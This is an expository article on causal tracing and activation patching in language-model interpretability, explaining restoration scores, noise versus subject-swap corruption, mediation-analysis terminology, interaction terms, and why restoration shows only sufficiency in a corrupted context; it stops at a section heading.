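# Restoring a single hidden state in causal tracing: what it measures and what it leaves unattributed

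## How causal tracing restores one hidden state and scores the result

Causal tracing is a method for finding which of a neural network's internal states carry the information behind a particular output. A researcher first runs the network on an intact input and saves its internal states. The researcher then runs it on a damaged copy of the input, which makes the right answer unlikely. Finally, the researcher repeats the damaged run but replaces the state at one point in the network with the saved state from the same point. The network computes the rest of the run from there, and the score is how much probability the right answer regains.

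Causal tracing is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's outputs by the computations inside it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method under that name and used it to map where the language model GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. Other papers call the same operation, or close relatives of it, activation patching, interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis. An activation is any set of numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) advises against the name "causal tracing" altogether. Some writers use it for any experiment that puts clean activations into a damaged run, while others use it only for the 2022 version, which damages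 the run with random noise.

### What there is to restore

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 XL splits "The Space Needle is in downtown" into seven: "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in" and "downtown". Each token starts as an embedding, a vector that depends only on the token and its position in the sequence. Each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers then updates the vector at every position. The vector at position i after layer l is a hidden state, written h(i, l). After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For this prompt, the relevant probability is that of "Seattle".

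A layer contains two modules. The attention module moves information between positions: at position i it computes a weighted mixture of material from the states at positions 1 to i and passes the result on. It consists of several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) consists of two matrices of weights with a nonlinear function between them, and it works on each position separately. Neither module replaces the hidden state. Each adds its output to what is already there:

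h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here a(i, l) is the output of attention and m(i, l) is the output of the MLP. Attention computes a(i, l) from the previous layer's hidden states at position i and every position before it. The MLP in GPT-2 computes m(i, l) from the sum h(i, l−1) + a(i, l), so its input includes what attention added at that layer.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the modules exchange information only through it. Interpretability researchers accordingly talk of modules "reading from" the stream and "writing to" it, which means taking a vector as input and adding one as output. If one applies the update equation over and over, back to the first layer, the hidden state turns into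 a plain total:

h(i, l) = embedding + the sum of a(i, k) + m(i, k) over every layer k up to l

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the equation in this form, leaving out a rescaling step that each module applies to its input. A module output is one term in the sum, and a hidden state is the whole sum so far, so restoring a hidden state restores every term in it at once.

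In GPT-style models, attention at each position uses information only from that position and earlier ones. A change to h(i, l) can therefore affect only later layers, and only at position i and the positions after it.

### The three runs

Meng and colleagues explain their procedure using the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual and the researcher saves every hidden state, which makes 336 for seven tokens and 48 layers. The researcher also records P_clean, the probability the model gives to "Seattle".

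In the corrupted run, the researcher damages the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The other words' embeddings are intact, but from the first layer on, attention mixes in information from the damaged positions, so the states at "is", "in" and "downtown" soon differ from their clean values too. The model then gives "Seattle" a lower probability, P_corrupted, than in the clean run.

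The restored run, which Meng and colleagues call "corrupted-with-restoration", starts from the same corrupted embeddings. Suppose the researcher has chosen the last subject token, "le", at layer 15. The run matches the corrupted run until that layer, where the software replaces the vector the model has just computed at "le" with the one from the clean run. The model then computes the rest with its ordinary weights and no further intervention. At the next layer, attention at "downtown" uses a clean vector at "le" and corrupted vectors at "The", "Space" and "Need". The run ends with a third probability for "Seattle", P_restored.

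Two differences between these probabilities define the scores:

total effect = P_clean − P_corrupted

indirect effect of h(i, l) = P_restored − P_corrupted

The total effect is how much the corruption lowered the answer's probability. The indirect effect is how much of that lost probability returned when one state was restored to its clean value. A full trace repeats the restored run for every combination of position and layer, 336 times here, and displays the indirect effects as a heatmap of tokens against layers. Averaging each effect over many prompts gives the average total effect and the average indirect effect.

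Some scores in the heatmap are known in advance. The output depends only on the last layer's hidden state at the last position, so restoring that state always recovers the whole total effect. If a prompt has words before the subject, the states at those words are identical in the clean and corrupted runs, because a token's state doesn't depend on later tokens, and restoring them has exactly zero effect. The other scores have to be computed, and they can be negative if restoring the clean state makes the answer less likely than it was in the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues found negative average scores in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX at positions before the last subject token.

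Raw differences are hard to compare between models because the same corruption may reduce probability far more in one model than in another. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) therefore divide each fact's indirect effect by its total effect and multiply by 100, so that 0 means no recovery beyond the corrupted run and 100 means full recovery. Meng and colleagues report the raw difference in percentage points of probability.

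### Noise and swaps

Everything in these scores depends on what "damaged" means, and there are two common answers.

Meng and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the embedding of each subject token, with mean zero and a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. They repeat this ten times for each prompt, with fresh noise each time. The method is convenient because it works on any prompt without further preparation, but the size of the noise matters. When they tried noise of one standard deviation, the total effect was so small that they could hardly make out the indirect effects.

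The alternative is to swap the subject for a similar one, which Zhang and Nanda (2023) call symmetric token replacement in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. For example, they turn "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in". The new subject must have the same number of tokens as the old one so that positions line up between the runs. Because the corrupted prompt is an ordinary sentence with its own answer, "Rome", the result can be scored by the difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" instead of the probability of "Paris". Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, partly because probability can miss components that make the right answer less likely.

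Noise and swaps also test different things. Because the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both landmarks in European capitals, a state that encodes only "this is a famous building" will be much the same in both runs, and restoring it will have almost no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". An experiment on this pair can find components that treat Merkel and Biden differently, but it will miss any that only establish that the answer is a country. Noise can remove both the subject's identity and the information that there was a recognizable subject at all.

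Restoration scores obtained with noise and with swapped subjects are not interchangeable. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts from the data of Meng and colleagues and restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL at the last subject token. With noise they saw a clear peak around layer 16, which almost disappeared when they swapped subjects instead. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states unlike any that normal text produces and so disrupts some of its mechanisms. They recommend swapping, but they don't call the noise results illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave the sharper peak.

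*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) replaces tokens with a mask symbol because diffusion language models learn by filling in masked text, so a masked prompt is an ordinary input for them.

### Where "indirect effect" comes from

The vocabulary is older than language models. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, discusses a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, and the aspirin has an effect of its own on the disease. The total effect of the drug is the difference in outcome between treating and not treating. To isolate the direct effect one can hold the aspirin constant and vary the drug. No such trick works for the indirect effect, the part that runs through the aspirin, because there is nothing to hold constant that would block the direct route and leave the other open. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each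 patient the amount of aspirin that he or she would have taken under treatment. In symbols, with x for treatment, x* for no treatment, Z for the aspirin and Y for the outcome:

indirect effect = E[Y(x*, Z(x))] − E[Y(x*)]

E stands for the average over patients. In causal tracing, x* is the corrupted prompt, x is the intact prompt, Z is a hidden state, and Y is the probability of "Seattle". The first term then corresponds to the restored run and the second to the corrupted run, and the formula gives the indirect effect.

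In medicine, the definition has a practical problem, which Pearl credits James Robins and Sander Greenland with pointing out in 1992. To know how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment, one would have to treat that patient, who would then no longer be untreated. Networks avoid this problem because a researcher can run the same model on both inputs as often as necessary and copy a vector from one run to the other.

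In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out this advantage and bring Pearl's analysis to language models, using it to study gender bias. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to about 13.1. Vig and colleagues define the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, about 92.6 here. For the indirect effect, they keep "nurse" in the prompt and set one component, a neuron or an attention head, to its value from the run with "man". Very few components mattered. In the smallest standard GPT-2, on one set of test sentences, changing 10 attention heads had as much effect as changing all 144.

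Meng and colleagues kept this scheme but asked about facts instead of pronouns and added noise instead of changing a word. The mediator, which was aspirin in the earlier example, could now be the entire hidden state at one position and layer.

### The 2022 experiment

Meng and colleagues wanted to trace facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, could produce. They had it complete a large number of factual templates, always choosing the most probable next token. They kept the texts in which the model generated the correct object before any other capitalized word, cut each text off just before that object, and drew 1,000 of the resulting prompts at random. These are the experiment's "known facts", although the model gave the correct token an average probability of only 27.0%.

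Adding noise of three standard deviations to the subject lowered this to 8.47%. The paper gives the average total effect as 18.6 percentage points, the gap that any restoration has to close.

Two regions of the heatmap stand out. One is in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, which Meng and colleagues call unsurprising because the model produces its prediction there. The other, which they present as a discovery, is in the middle layers at the last token of the subject (the "le" of "Space Needle"), several words before the model has to name a city. The average indirect effect there peaks at 8.7 points, at layer 15. Restoring that one vector, in a run where the whole subject had been corrupted with noise from the start, recovered a little under half of what the noise had destroyed.

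The 8.7-point gain is the average for one fixed layer across all 1,000 facts. Picking the best layer at the last subject token separately for each fact gives an average restored probability of 19.5%, a gain of about 11 points. An appendix to the paper also gives 15.0% as the average restored probability around layer 15, but that would be a gain of only 6.5 points, which does not match the 8.7 in the main text. The peak is large by any of these figures. Restoring the last state at the last position returns all 18.6 points by itself, so the effects of that state and the one at layer 15 add up to more than the total. The 8.7 points therefore can't be read as a separate portion of the 18.6.

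Individual facts also differ from the average. For a prompt about Windows Media Player, Meng and colleagues found the decisive states at "Windows", the first word of the name. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced rewordings of the same fact in GPT-2 XL. The effect peaked at layer 18 for "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and at layer 14 for "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". For three prompts about the Eiffel Tower, it peaked at layers 12, 16 and 20. These few cases come from a demonstration of a software tool, but they show that a single fact may peak at a layer other than 15, where the average peaks.

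The broad pattern also appears in other models. Meng and colleagues saw it in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, with the peak at different depths. Park and Jo applied the same three runs and noise level to Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. All four showed both regions, although the peaks in the diffusion models were weaker and more spread out. Meng and colleagues also restored module outputs, ten consecutive layers at a time, and froze MLPs at their corrupted values to learn which modules were responsible for the effect at the subject.

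The score of 8.7 for the hidden state at layer 15 doesn't show which parts of the network are responsible for the effect, which was a reason to investigate further. The paper numbers layers from 0, so this state is the sum of an embedding and the outputs of sixteen attention modules and sixteen MLPs, all computed on the intact prompt. Another 32 layers, which run on a mixture of clean and corrupted vectors, lie between this state and the word "Seattle".

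## What the score estimates: sufficiency in a corrupted context

Each score in a causal trace compares two runs of one model on one damaged prompt, and the only thing the researcher changes between them is a single vector. To state exactly what this comparison measures, write a for the clean input, a' for the corrupted input, M for the state or module that the researcher patches, and Y for the number taken from the output, such as the probability of "Seattle". M(a) is the value of M in the clean run. Y(a', M(a)) is the output of a run on the corrupted input in which M has that clean value. The restoration score is then

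indirect effect = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')

A large value means that M(a) was enough to bring the answer back while every route around M carried corrupted information, given this corruption, this prompt and the rest of the network as it stood. It does not show that the model needs M on an intact prompt, and often the model does not.

### Two definitions of the indirect effect

The formula is what Pearl calls the natural indirect effect. The terminology is confusing because epidemiologists use two versions of the indirect effect, which James Robins and Sander Greenland distinguished in 1992 as "pure" and "total". *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) notes that Pearl's label, "natural", later became popular.

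In the drug example, Pearl's version supplies the extra aspirin without the drug. The other version supplies the drug without the extra aspirin and measures how much patients lose compared with full treatment. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele calls Pearl's version the pure indirect effect and uses "natural indirect effect" for the other. In a network, the other version runs the model on the clean input but substitutes the corrupted value of M. Interpretability researchers call this noising, and they call restoration denoising.

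noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) follows VanderWeele's usage because noising is now the more common experiment. "Natural indirect effect" therefore refers to opposite experiments in that paper and in Pearl's.

| Formula | Experiment | Pearl's name | VanderWeele's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | denoising, including causal tracing | natural indirect effect | pure indirect effect |
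| Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | noising | the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, with its sign flipped | natural indirect effect |

### The interaction term

Both experiments patch the same M with values from the same two inputs, so one might expect them to give the same number. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show why they usually don't. There are four possible runs: everything corrupted, only M clean, everything clean except M, and everything clean. The indirect effect is the gain from making only M clean. The pure direct effect is the gain from making everything clean except M:

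pure direct effect = Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')

If these two gains simply added up, their sum would be the total effect, Y(a) − Y(a'). The interaction is whatever is left over:

interaction = Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')

So the total effect is the indirect effect plus the pure direct effect plus the interaction. The noising effect is the total effect minus the pure direct effect, which leaves

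noising effect = indirect effect + interaction

VanderWeele's "mediated interaction" has the same formula, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives for medical studies. Such a dependence can be strong enough to reverse the direction of a factor's effect. In a study of infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues use as an example, alcohol appeared to raise the risk in younger people and lower it in older ones.

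In a network, the other factor is the bypass, every route from input to output that avoids M. When M is an attention head, the bypass consists of the other heads in its layer and the residual stream it adds to. When M is a whole hidden state, restoring it cleans the entire stream at that position, so the bypass consists of the hidden states at the other positions. The last layer's state at the last position has no bypass, so its interaction is zero.

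In Meng and colleagues' experiment, restoring the state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points lost. In the decomposition, the remaining 9.9 points are the sum of the pure direct effect and the interaction. This sum isn't necessarily what the paths that bypass the state contribute on their own, because part of it may be a gain that appears only when both the state and those paths are clean. Separating the two terms requires a noising run at the same state.

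### One head, two verdicts

The gap between the two experiments can be very large. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task, in which the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified 26 heads that carry out this task and labeled them by function. The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Each of the 1,000 corrupted prompts keeps the sentence but replaces the names with three unrelated ones, so no name appears twice.

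| Head | Function | Indirect effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover: copies a name to the output | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| L9H6 | name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L5H5 | induction: helps detect the repeated name | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition: steers name movers away from the repeated name | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover: pushes toward the wrong name | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

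L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9. Its clean output contains "Mary", so putting that output into a run about three other people raises the score by 2.575, more than any other head does. Corrupting the same head in the clean run lowers the score by only 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294, the twelfth-largest drop, so the model hardly depends on L9H9 when everything else is intact. For L9H6, restoring the head in the corrupted run and corrupting it in the clean run both raise the score, so the two experiments give its contribution opposite signs.

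Conversely, L5H5 is the second most important head by noising, but restoring it has almost no effect. A clean signal about which name is repeated helps little in a run where the name movers have no "Mary" to copy.

The top 26 heads in either ranking omit part of the known mechanism. Noising places all nine heads that detect repetition or support its detection in the top 26, while restoration places only one of them, L5H5, there, at rank 19. Restoration ranks four backup heads, which behave like name movers, between 4th and 12th, while noising ranks them between 15th and 128th.

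These are averages, and for 22 of the 26 heads the standard deviation of the indirect effect across prompt pairs is larger than its mean. The interaction is a single number between M and the rest of the model, so it cannot identify which other component is involved. A negative value suggests that another component does the same job as M. For the backup heads, the obvious candidates are the name movers, but corrupting them left the noising effect almost unchanged for three of the four heads, so that explanation fails for those three.

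### When the two experiments agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings on five tasks with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word between singular and plural. It was 0.919 for the indirect object task when the corruption only swapped the names, and 0.603 for the gender bias task of Vig and colleagues. It was 0.509 for the indirect object task with three unrelated names, and 0.513 for a task about which two-digit year comes after another. In larger models, the correlations for these last two settings were lower, falling to 0.15 for indirect objects in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for years in GPT-2 XL.

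The reason follows from the mathematical definition of an interaction. Let g(s, t) be the output when M moves a fraction s of the way from its corrupted value to its clean value and the bypass moves a fraction t of the way. The four runs are the corners of a square, where s and t are each 0 or 1.

The corrupted run is g(0, 0) and the clean run is g(1, 1). The restored run, in which only M is clean, is g(1, 0). The noising run, in which only the bypass is clean, is g(0, 1).

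The indirect effect is the change in g as s goes from 0 to 1 while t stays at 0. The noising effect is the same change while t stays at 1. They differ only if moving the bypass changes how strongly the output responds to M, and the size of that change is a second derivative of g. For a head or an MLP, Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

Here δ_M is the difference between M's clean and corrupted outputs, δ_B is the same difference for the bypass, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is therefore at most the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature in that region. Similar prompts make both δ_M and δ_B small, so the product of their lengths is even smaller. If the later layers respond linearly, the curvature and the interaction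 are both zero, however different the prompts are.

This is an upper limit, so similar prompts make a large interaction unlikely, but different prompts don't guarantee one. The experiments fit the formula reasonably well. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched value of six heads from clean to corrupted, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The formula may also explain why Vig and colleagues could assume no interaction. In one of their datasets, the prompts in each pair differed by a single pronoun, and the two effects were nearly equal across attention heads.

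The same reasoning exposes a weakness in some benchmarks for these methods. They use transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from human-written code, so the correct explanation is known in advance. Tracr gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, so most operations never mix the patched value with anything else that the corruption changed. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found interactions below 0.00001 for every component and input pair. A method can therefore do well on these models without being tested on the interactions that make the two rankings differ in GPT-2.

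The choice of Y can add its own nonlinearity, which matters for causal tracing because Meng and colleagues scored probabilities. Suppose that M and its bypass each add 2 to the right answer's logit, and that in the corrupted run this logit is 4 below the value that gives a probability of 50%. In logits, the indirect effect and the noising effect are both 2, and there is no interaction. In probabilities, the four runs give 1.8%, 11.9%, 11.9% and 50%, so the indirect effect is 10.1 percentage points and the noising effect is 38.1, although the network is the same. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise warn that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. This is one reason to prefer logit differences when comparing states.

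### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the disagreement between the experiments with two imaginary circuits. Components A and B feed a third component, C, which alone affects the output. The output is 1 if C produces the right result and 0 otherwise.

If C depends on having both A and B, the circuit is an AND gate. Restoring A in the corrupted run doesn't bring the answer back, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A in the clean run loses the answer. If either one is enough for C, the circuit is an OR gate. Restoring A in the corrupted run then brings the answer back, and corrupting A in the clean run preserves the answer, because B is still clean.

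| Circuit | Indirect effect of A | Noising effect of A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| C = A OR B | 1 | 0 | −1 |

B has the same scores as A in both circuits. Each component is necessary but not sufficient in the AND gate, and sufficient but not necessary in the OR gate, so neither property implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda accordingly describe denoising as a test of what is sufficient to restore a behavior and noising as a test of what is necessary to maintain it.

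*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie that is similar to the AND gate. A drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works.

Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit in a language model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head alone fails because the neuron still receives the wrong second word. A trace that restores one component at a time would therefore give the head a score of zero, although the circuit needs it. The pale areas of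 a causal tracing heatmap can contain such components, so a low score is weak evidence that a state is irrelevant.

A high score has the opposite weakness, because the state may have substitutes. Some attention heads have little effect until a researcher disables another head, and then partly compensate for it. Heimersheim and Nanda treat these backup heads as imperfect OR gates and cite a 2023 study in which they offset about 70% of the disabled head's contribution. Noising would then register only the remaining 30%.

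However, the sign of a real component's interaction doesn't always correspond to a gate. L10H7 has a positive interaction, like a component of an AND gate, but it harms performance in both experiments. Putting its clean output into the corrupted run worsens the score by 1.614, and removing that output from the clean run improves the score by 1.249. The interaction is positive because the rest of the model offsets some of the harm. L5H5 also has a positive interaction, but because its signal needs other clean components to be useful.

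### Patching and deletion measure different quantities

Researchers often test necessity by ablation, which means deleting a component instead of giving it a value from another prompt. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that patching and ablation can disagree even when there are no interactions.

The proof uses an idealized network that chooses between two answers. Each component i adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, multiplied by a number α_i(x) that depends on the input x. The network adds up the effects of all components on a decision score and gives answer A if the score is positive and answer B if it is negative. If β_i is the effect of one unit of component i, its contribution on input x is β_i α_i(x). Take one input, x_A, for which A is correct, and another, x_B, for which B is correct. During the run on x_B, the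 two interventions change the decision score by

patching in the value from x_A: β_i (α_i(x_A) − α_i(x_B))

deleting the component: −β_i α_i(x_B)

The effect of patching a component depends on how the two inputs differ, while the effect of deleting it depends on its absolute level on one of them, so neither effect limits the size of the other.

Khemais gives a family of examples, the smallest of which has two identical components. On x_B each contributes −0.5, so the score is −1 and the network correctly answers B. On x_A each contributes +1, and the network correctly answers A. Patching either component from x_A into the run on x_B is sufficient to flip the answer to A, because it changes the score from −1 to +0.5. But neither component is necessary for the answer B, because deleting either one changes the score only to −0.5.

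Because contributions add in this model, denoising and noising would give the same number. Patching and deletion disagree because patching compares a component with itself on another prompt, while deletion compares it with its absence. A component that contributes equally on both prompts has a patching effect of zero, even if the model would fail without it. A restoration score can therefore be low for a component whose ablation breaks the model, or high for one whose ablation does no harm.

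How well the theorem applies to a real network depends on how close the effects of its components are to additive. Khemais trained small transformers on an artificial task and tested 39 ablations. The larger the measured interaction, the worse the idealized model predicted the result (rank correlation −0.83). The first 14 ablations suggested a sharp threshold below which the model could be trusted, but the other 25 did not support it. The predicted combination did occur in a trained network, where patching one site shifted the output by more than the whole difference between the two inputs, while ablating the same site left most answers correct.

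### Which claims a restoration supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask how strong a conclusion such experiments justify. They use Pearl's "ladder" of three kinds of causal question. From lowest to highest, associational questions are about whether two things occur together, interventional questions are about what happens when someone changes one of them, and counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. Evidence that answers one kind of question does not generally settle a question higher on the ladder.

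Joshi and colleagues class activation patching as interventional evidence, which supports the claim that changing a particular state changes the output by some average amount on the prompts tested. Papers often call the state "the mechanism" for a behavior. This implies that the model needs the state and that no other state could take its place, but a successful restoration establishes neither. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the method behind them allowed. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. The count also depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates".

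Joshi and colleagues set a strict standard for necessity. They treat the claim that a given output would have been different without the state as counterfactual, so it requires a model of what else stays fixed. They see noising as a practical step toward establishing it. This is easier in networks than in medicine, since anyone with the weights can rerun the same prompt with M changed. But the result still depends on what replaces M and on how the other components respond, as L9H9 and Khemais's example illustrate. A noising run therefore shows necessity in context, just as a restoration shows sufficiency in context. Uniqueness is harder to establish, because no experiment on M alone can rule out an untested substitute.

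### The corruption is part of the context

In the formula for the indirect effect, the corrupted input appears in both terms, but the restored value M(a) does not depend on it. A researcher who switches from noise to swapped subjects therefore restores the same vector, so any change in the score must come from the corrupted context. Zhang and Nanda found such a change in GPT-2 XL, where the peaks at the last subject token were two to five times as high with Gaussian noise as with swapped subjects.

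Zhang and Nanda looked for the cause in GPT-2 small, using the indirect object task. On clean prompts, the name mover heads direct 58% of their attention to "Mary". When the second "John" becomes "Mary", the correct answer becomes "John", and the heads shift their attention to it as usual. Adding noise to the second "John" instead splits their attention between "Mary" (26%) and the first "John" (21%). The noise removes information and also disrupts the heads that would use it.

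Restoring the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which guide the name movers, recovers 104% of the lost logit difference when the corruption is a swapped name, but 49% when it is noise. The restored vectors are the same in both cases, but under noise the name movers also receive other corrupted information, which the restoration doesn't correct. Noise can even produce a score with the wrong sign. L0H10, an early head that signals the repeated name, appeared to harm performance under noise, although other evidence shows that it helps.

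Noise therefore lowers the score in this case, whereas it raised the peak for factual recall, so no general correction factor can convert one method's scores into the other's. Zhang and Nanda don't call their noise results illusory, but they think noise could conceivably produce illusory results in some settings. Each score correctly measures what a state can do in the corrupted context where it is restored. How closely each context resembles the model's normal working conditions remains an open question, but the attention patterns suggest that swapping comes closer.

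Even when the altered prompt is an ordinary sentence, small differences in wording determine what an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda compare several ways of altering "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". If only the second "John" becomes "Mary", the answer changes from "Mary", the second name in the sentence, to "John", the first. Restoring a state that encodes either the name or its position can then have an effect. If the opening also becomes "Mary and John", the answer is still "John", but it is the second name, as in the original. A state that encodes only "the second name" has the same value in both runs, so restoring it has no effect.

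Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of which names to change can affect which heads are detected. When they swapped the second "John", only one of the three name movers met their detection criterion. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary", all three met it with almost every technique they tried. Noising is just as sensitive to the choice of corruption. L5H5 ranks second among heads when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names, but it and the other three induction heads drop out of the top 26 when the corruption only swaps the names.

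Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploration, because these changes help establish what each component tracks. They recommend confirming a finished explanation with a wide range of prompts that vary everything the explanation mentions.

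## The layers before the restored state

The layers before a restored state can influence its score only through the vectors they produce. In Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a'), the clean input appears only inside M(a), and the clean run has finished before the software inserts M(a). In the Space Needle example, the layers up to 15 also process the noisy subject during the restored run, but the software replaces the state they produce at "le" with the saved one. The saved state combines the clean results of all 32 modules in those layers, so the score is a single number for all of them, whether a module helped retrieve the city or added nothing useful.

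### Two networks with the same score

Two made-up networks show how much this can hide. Both store a small table that maps subject code 3 to the answer 8 and subject code 0 to the answer 1. The clean input is 3, the corrupted input is 0, and Y is the output, so the total effect is 8 − 1 = 7. Network A looks up the answer and then copies it to the output, while Network B copies the code first and looks up the answer afterwards. The researcher restores the state halfway through each network.

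| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Step before the state | look up | copy |
| State in the clean run | 8 | 3 |
| State in the corrupted run | 1 | 0 |
| Step after the state | copy | look up |
| Output of the restored run | 8 | 8 |
| Indirect effect | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

The score is perfect in both networks, although the lookup comes before the state in A and after it in B. In this example, one could tell the networks apart by reading the state, which is 8 in one and 3 in the other. But a hidden state in a language model is a long list of unlabeled numbers, and the researcher is usually trying to find out whether it contains "Seattle" or only "Space Needle".

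The score also doesn't depend on how a network computed its state. Suppose a third network raises 2 to the power of the code instead of using a table, which also turns 3 into 8 and 0 into 1. It then copies the result, as A does. Its states and outputs match A's in every run, so its score matches too. Any earlier computation that produces the same clean value gives the same score, as long as the corrupted run also stays the same.

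*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) describes causal tracing as an estimate of a representation's information content, which shows where information about the answer is present. That description fits A and B equally well, because 8 and 3 are each enough for the later steps, so it doesn't identify which step contained the table. *Weight Patching* (2026) likewise argues that evidence from activations alone cannot show where in a model's parameters a capability is stored.

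### States that always recover everything

Restoring the last layer's state at the last token always recovers the total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that this holds for any "complete cut", which they define as either this final state or the states at all positions of one layer, provided the two prompts have the same length. Restoring a complete cut gives every later step the same input as in the clean run, so the model produces the clean output and the score equals the total effect.

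The proof doesn't depend on what the earlier layers did, so a perfect score at a complete cut gives no information about them. Some researchers use this result to test their software. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained copies of Mamba-130M, a 24-block language model that carries information forward in a running memory instead of using attention, on two tasks: tracking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. Restoring the state after the final block, at the position where the model gives its answer, recovered exactly 1.000 of the lost logit on both tasks, a result Jiang calls trivial. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) includes the same kind of check, called "trivial recovery", in which the effect should be close to one regardless of what the state contains.

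Jiang's more informative result comes from one block earlier, where recovery was 0.975 for the bits and 0.984 for the brackets. The last block still received a corrupted history from every other position, but this made little difference. The state at the answer position was therefore nearly sufficient after 23 blocks, though the result doesn't establish which of those blocks made it so.

Perfect scores can also occur at the beginning of a trace. If the subject is a single token, the noise damages only one embedding, and restoring that embedding recreates the clean prompt. The embedding's score therefore equals the total effect, even though no layer has run yet.

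Several states along the same chain can therefore each score 100%. In network A, the input code, the middle state and the output each have an indirect effect of 7. These add up to 21, though the total effect is only 7. The same applies to whole layers. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) describes restoring one full layer at a time in TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables, as a way to measure the total information at each depth. But if every full layer is a complete cut, restoring any one of them recovers the total effect, so the score is the same at every depth.

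A single score of this kind can exceed the total effect, so scores can't be read as shares of it. On a sentiment task, Tanyel and Ayvaz restored the states at a sentence's adjective and verb in the language model Pythia-410m. At layers 14 and 15 this recovered 120.3% and 121.7% of the total effect, which means that a mixture of clean and corrupted states moved the answer further than the clean sentence did. This happened in only one of the seven models they tested. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports a related problem for single paths through an image network. A path's patching effect varies with the context, and in any one context the effects lack "completeness", meaning that they don't add up to the whole.

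### How a neuron can hide the head that feeds it

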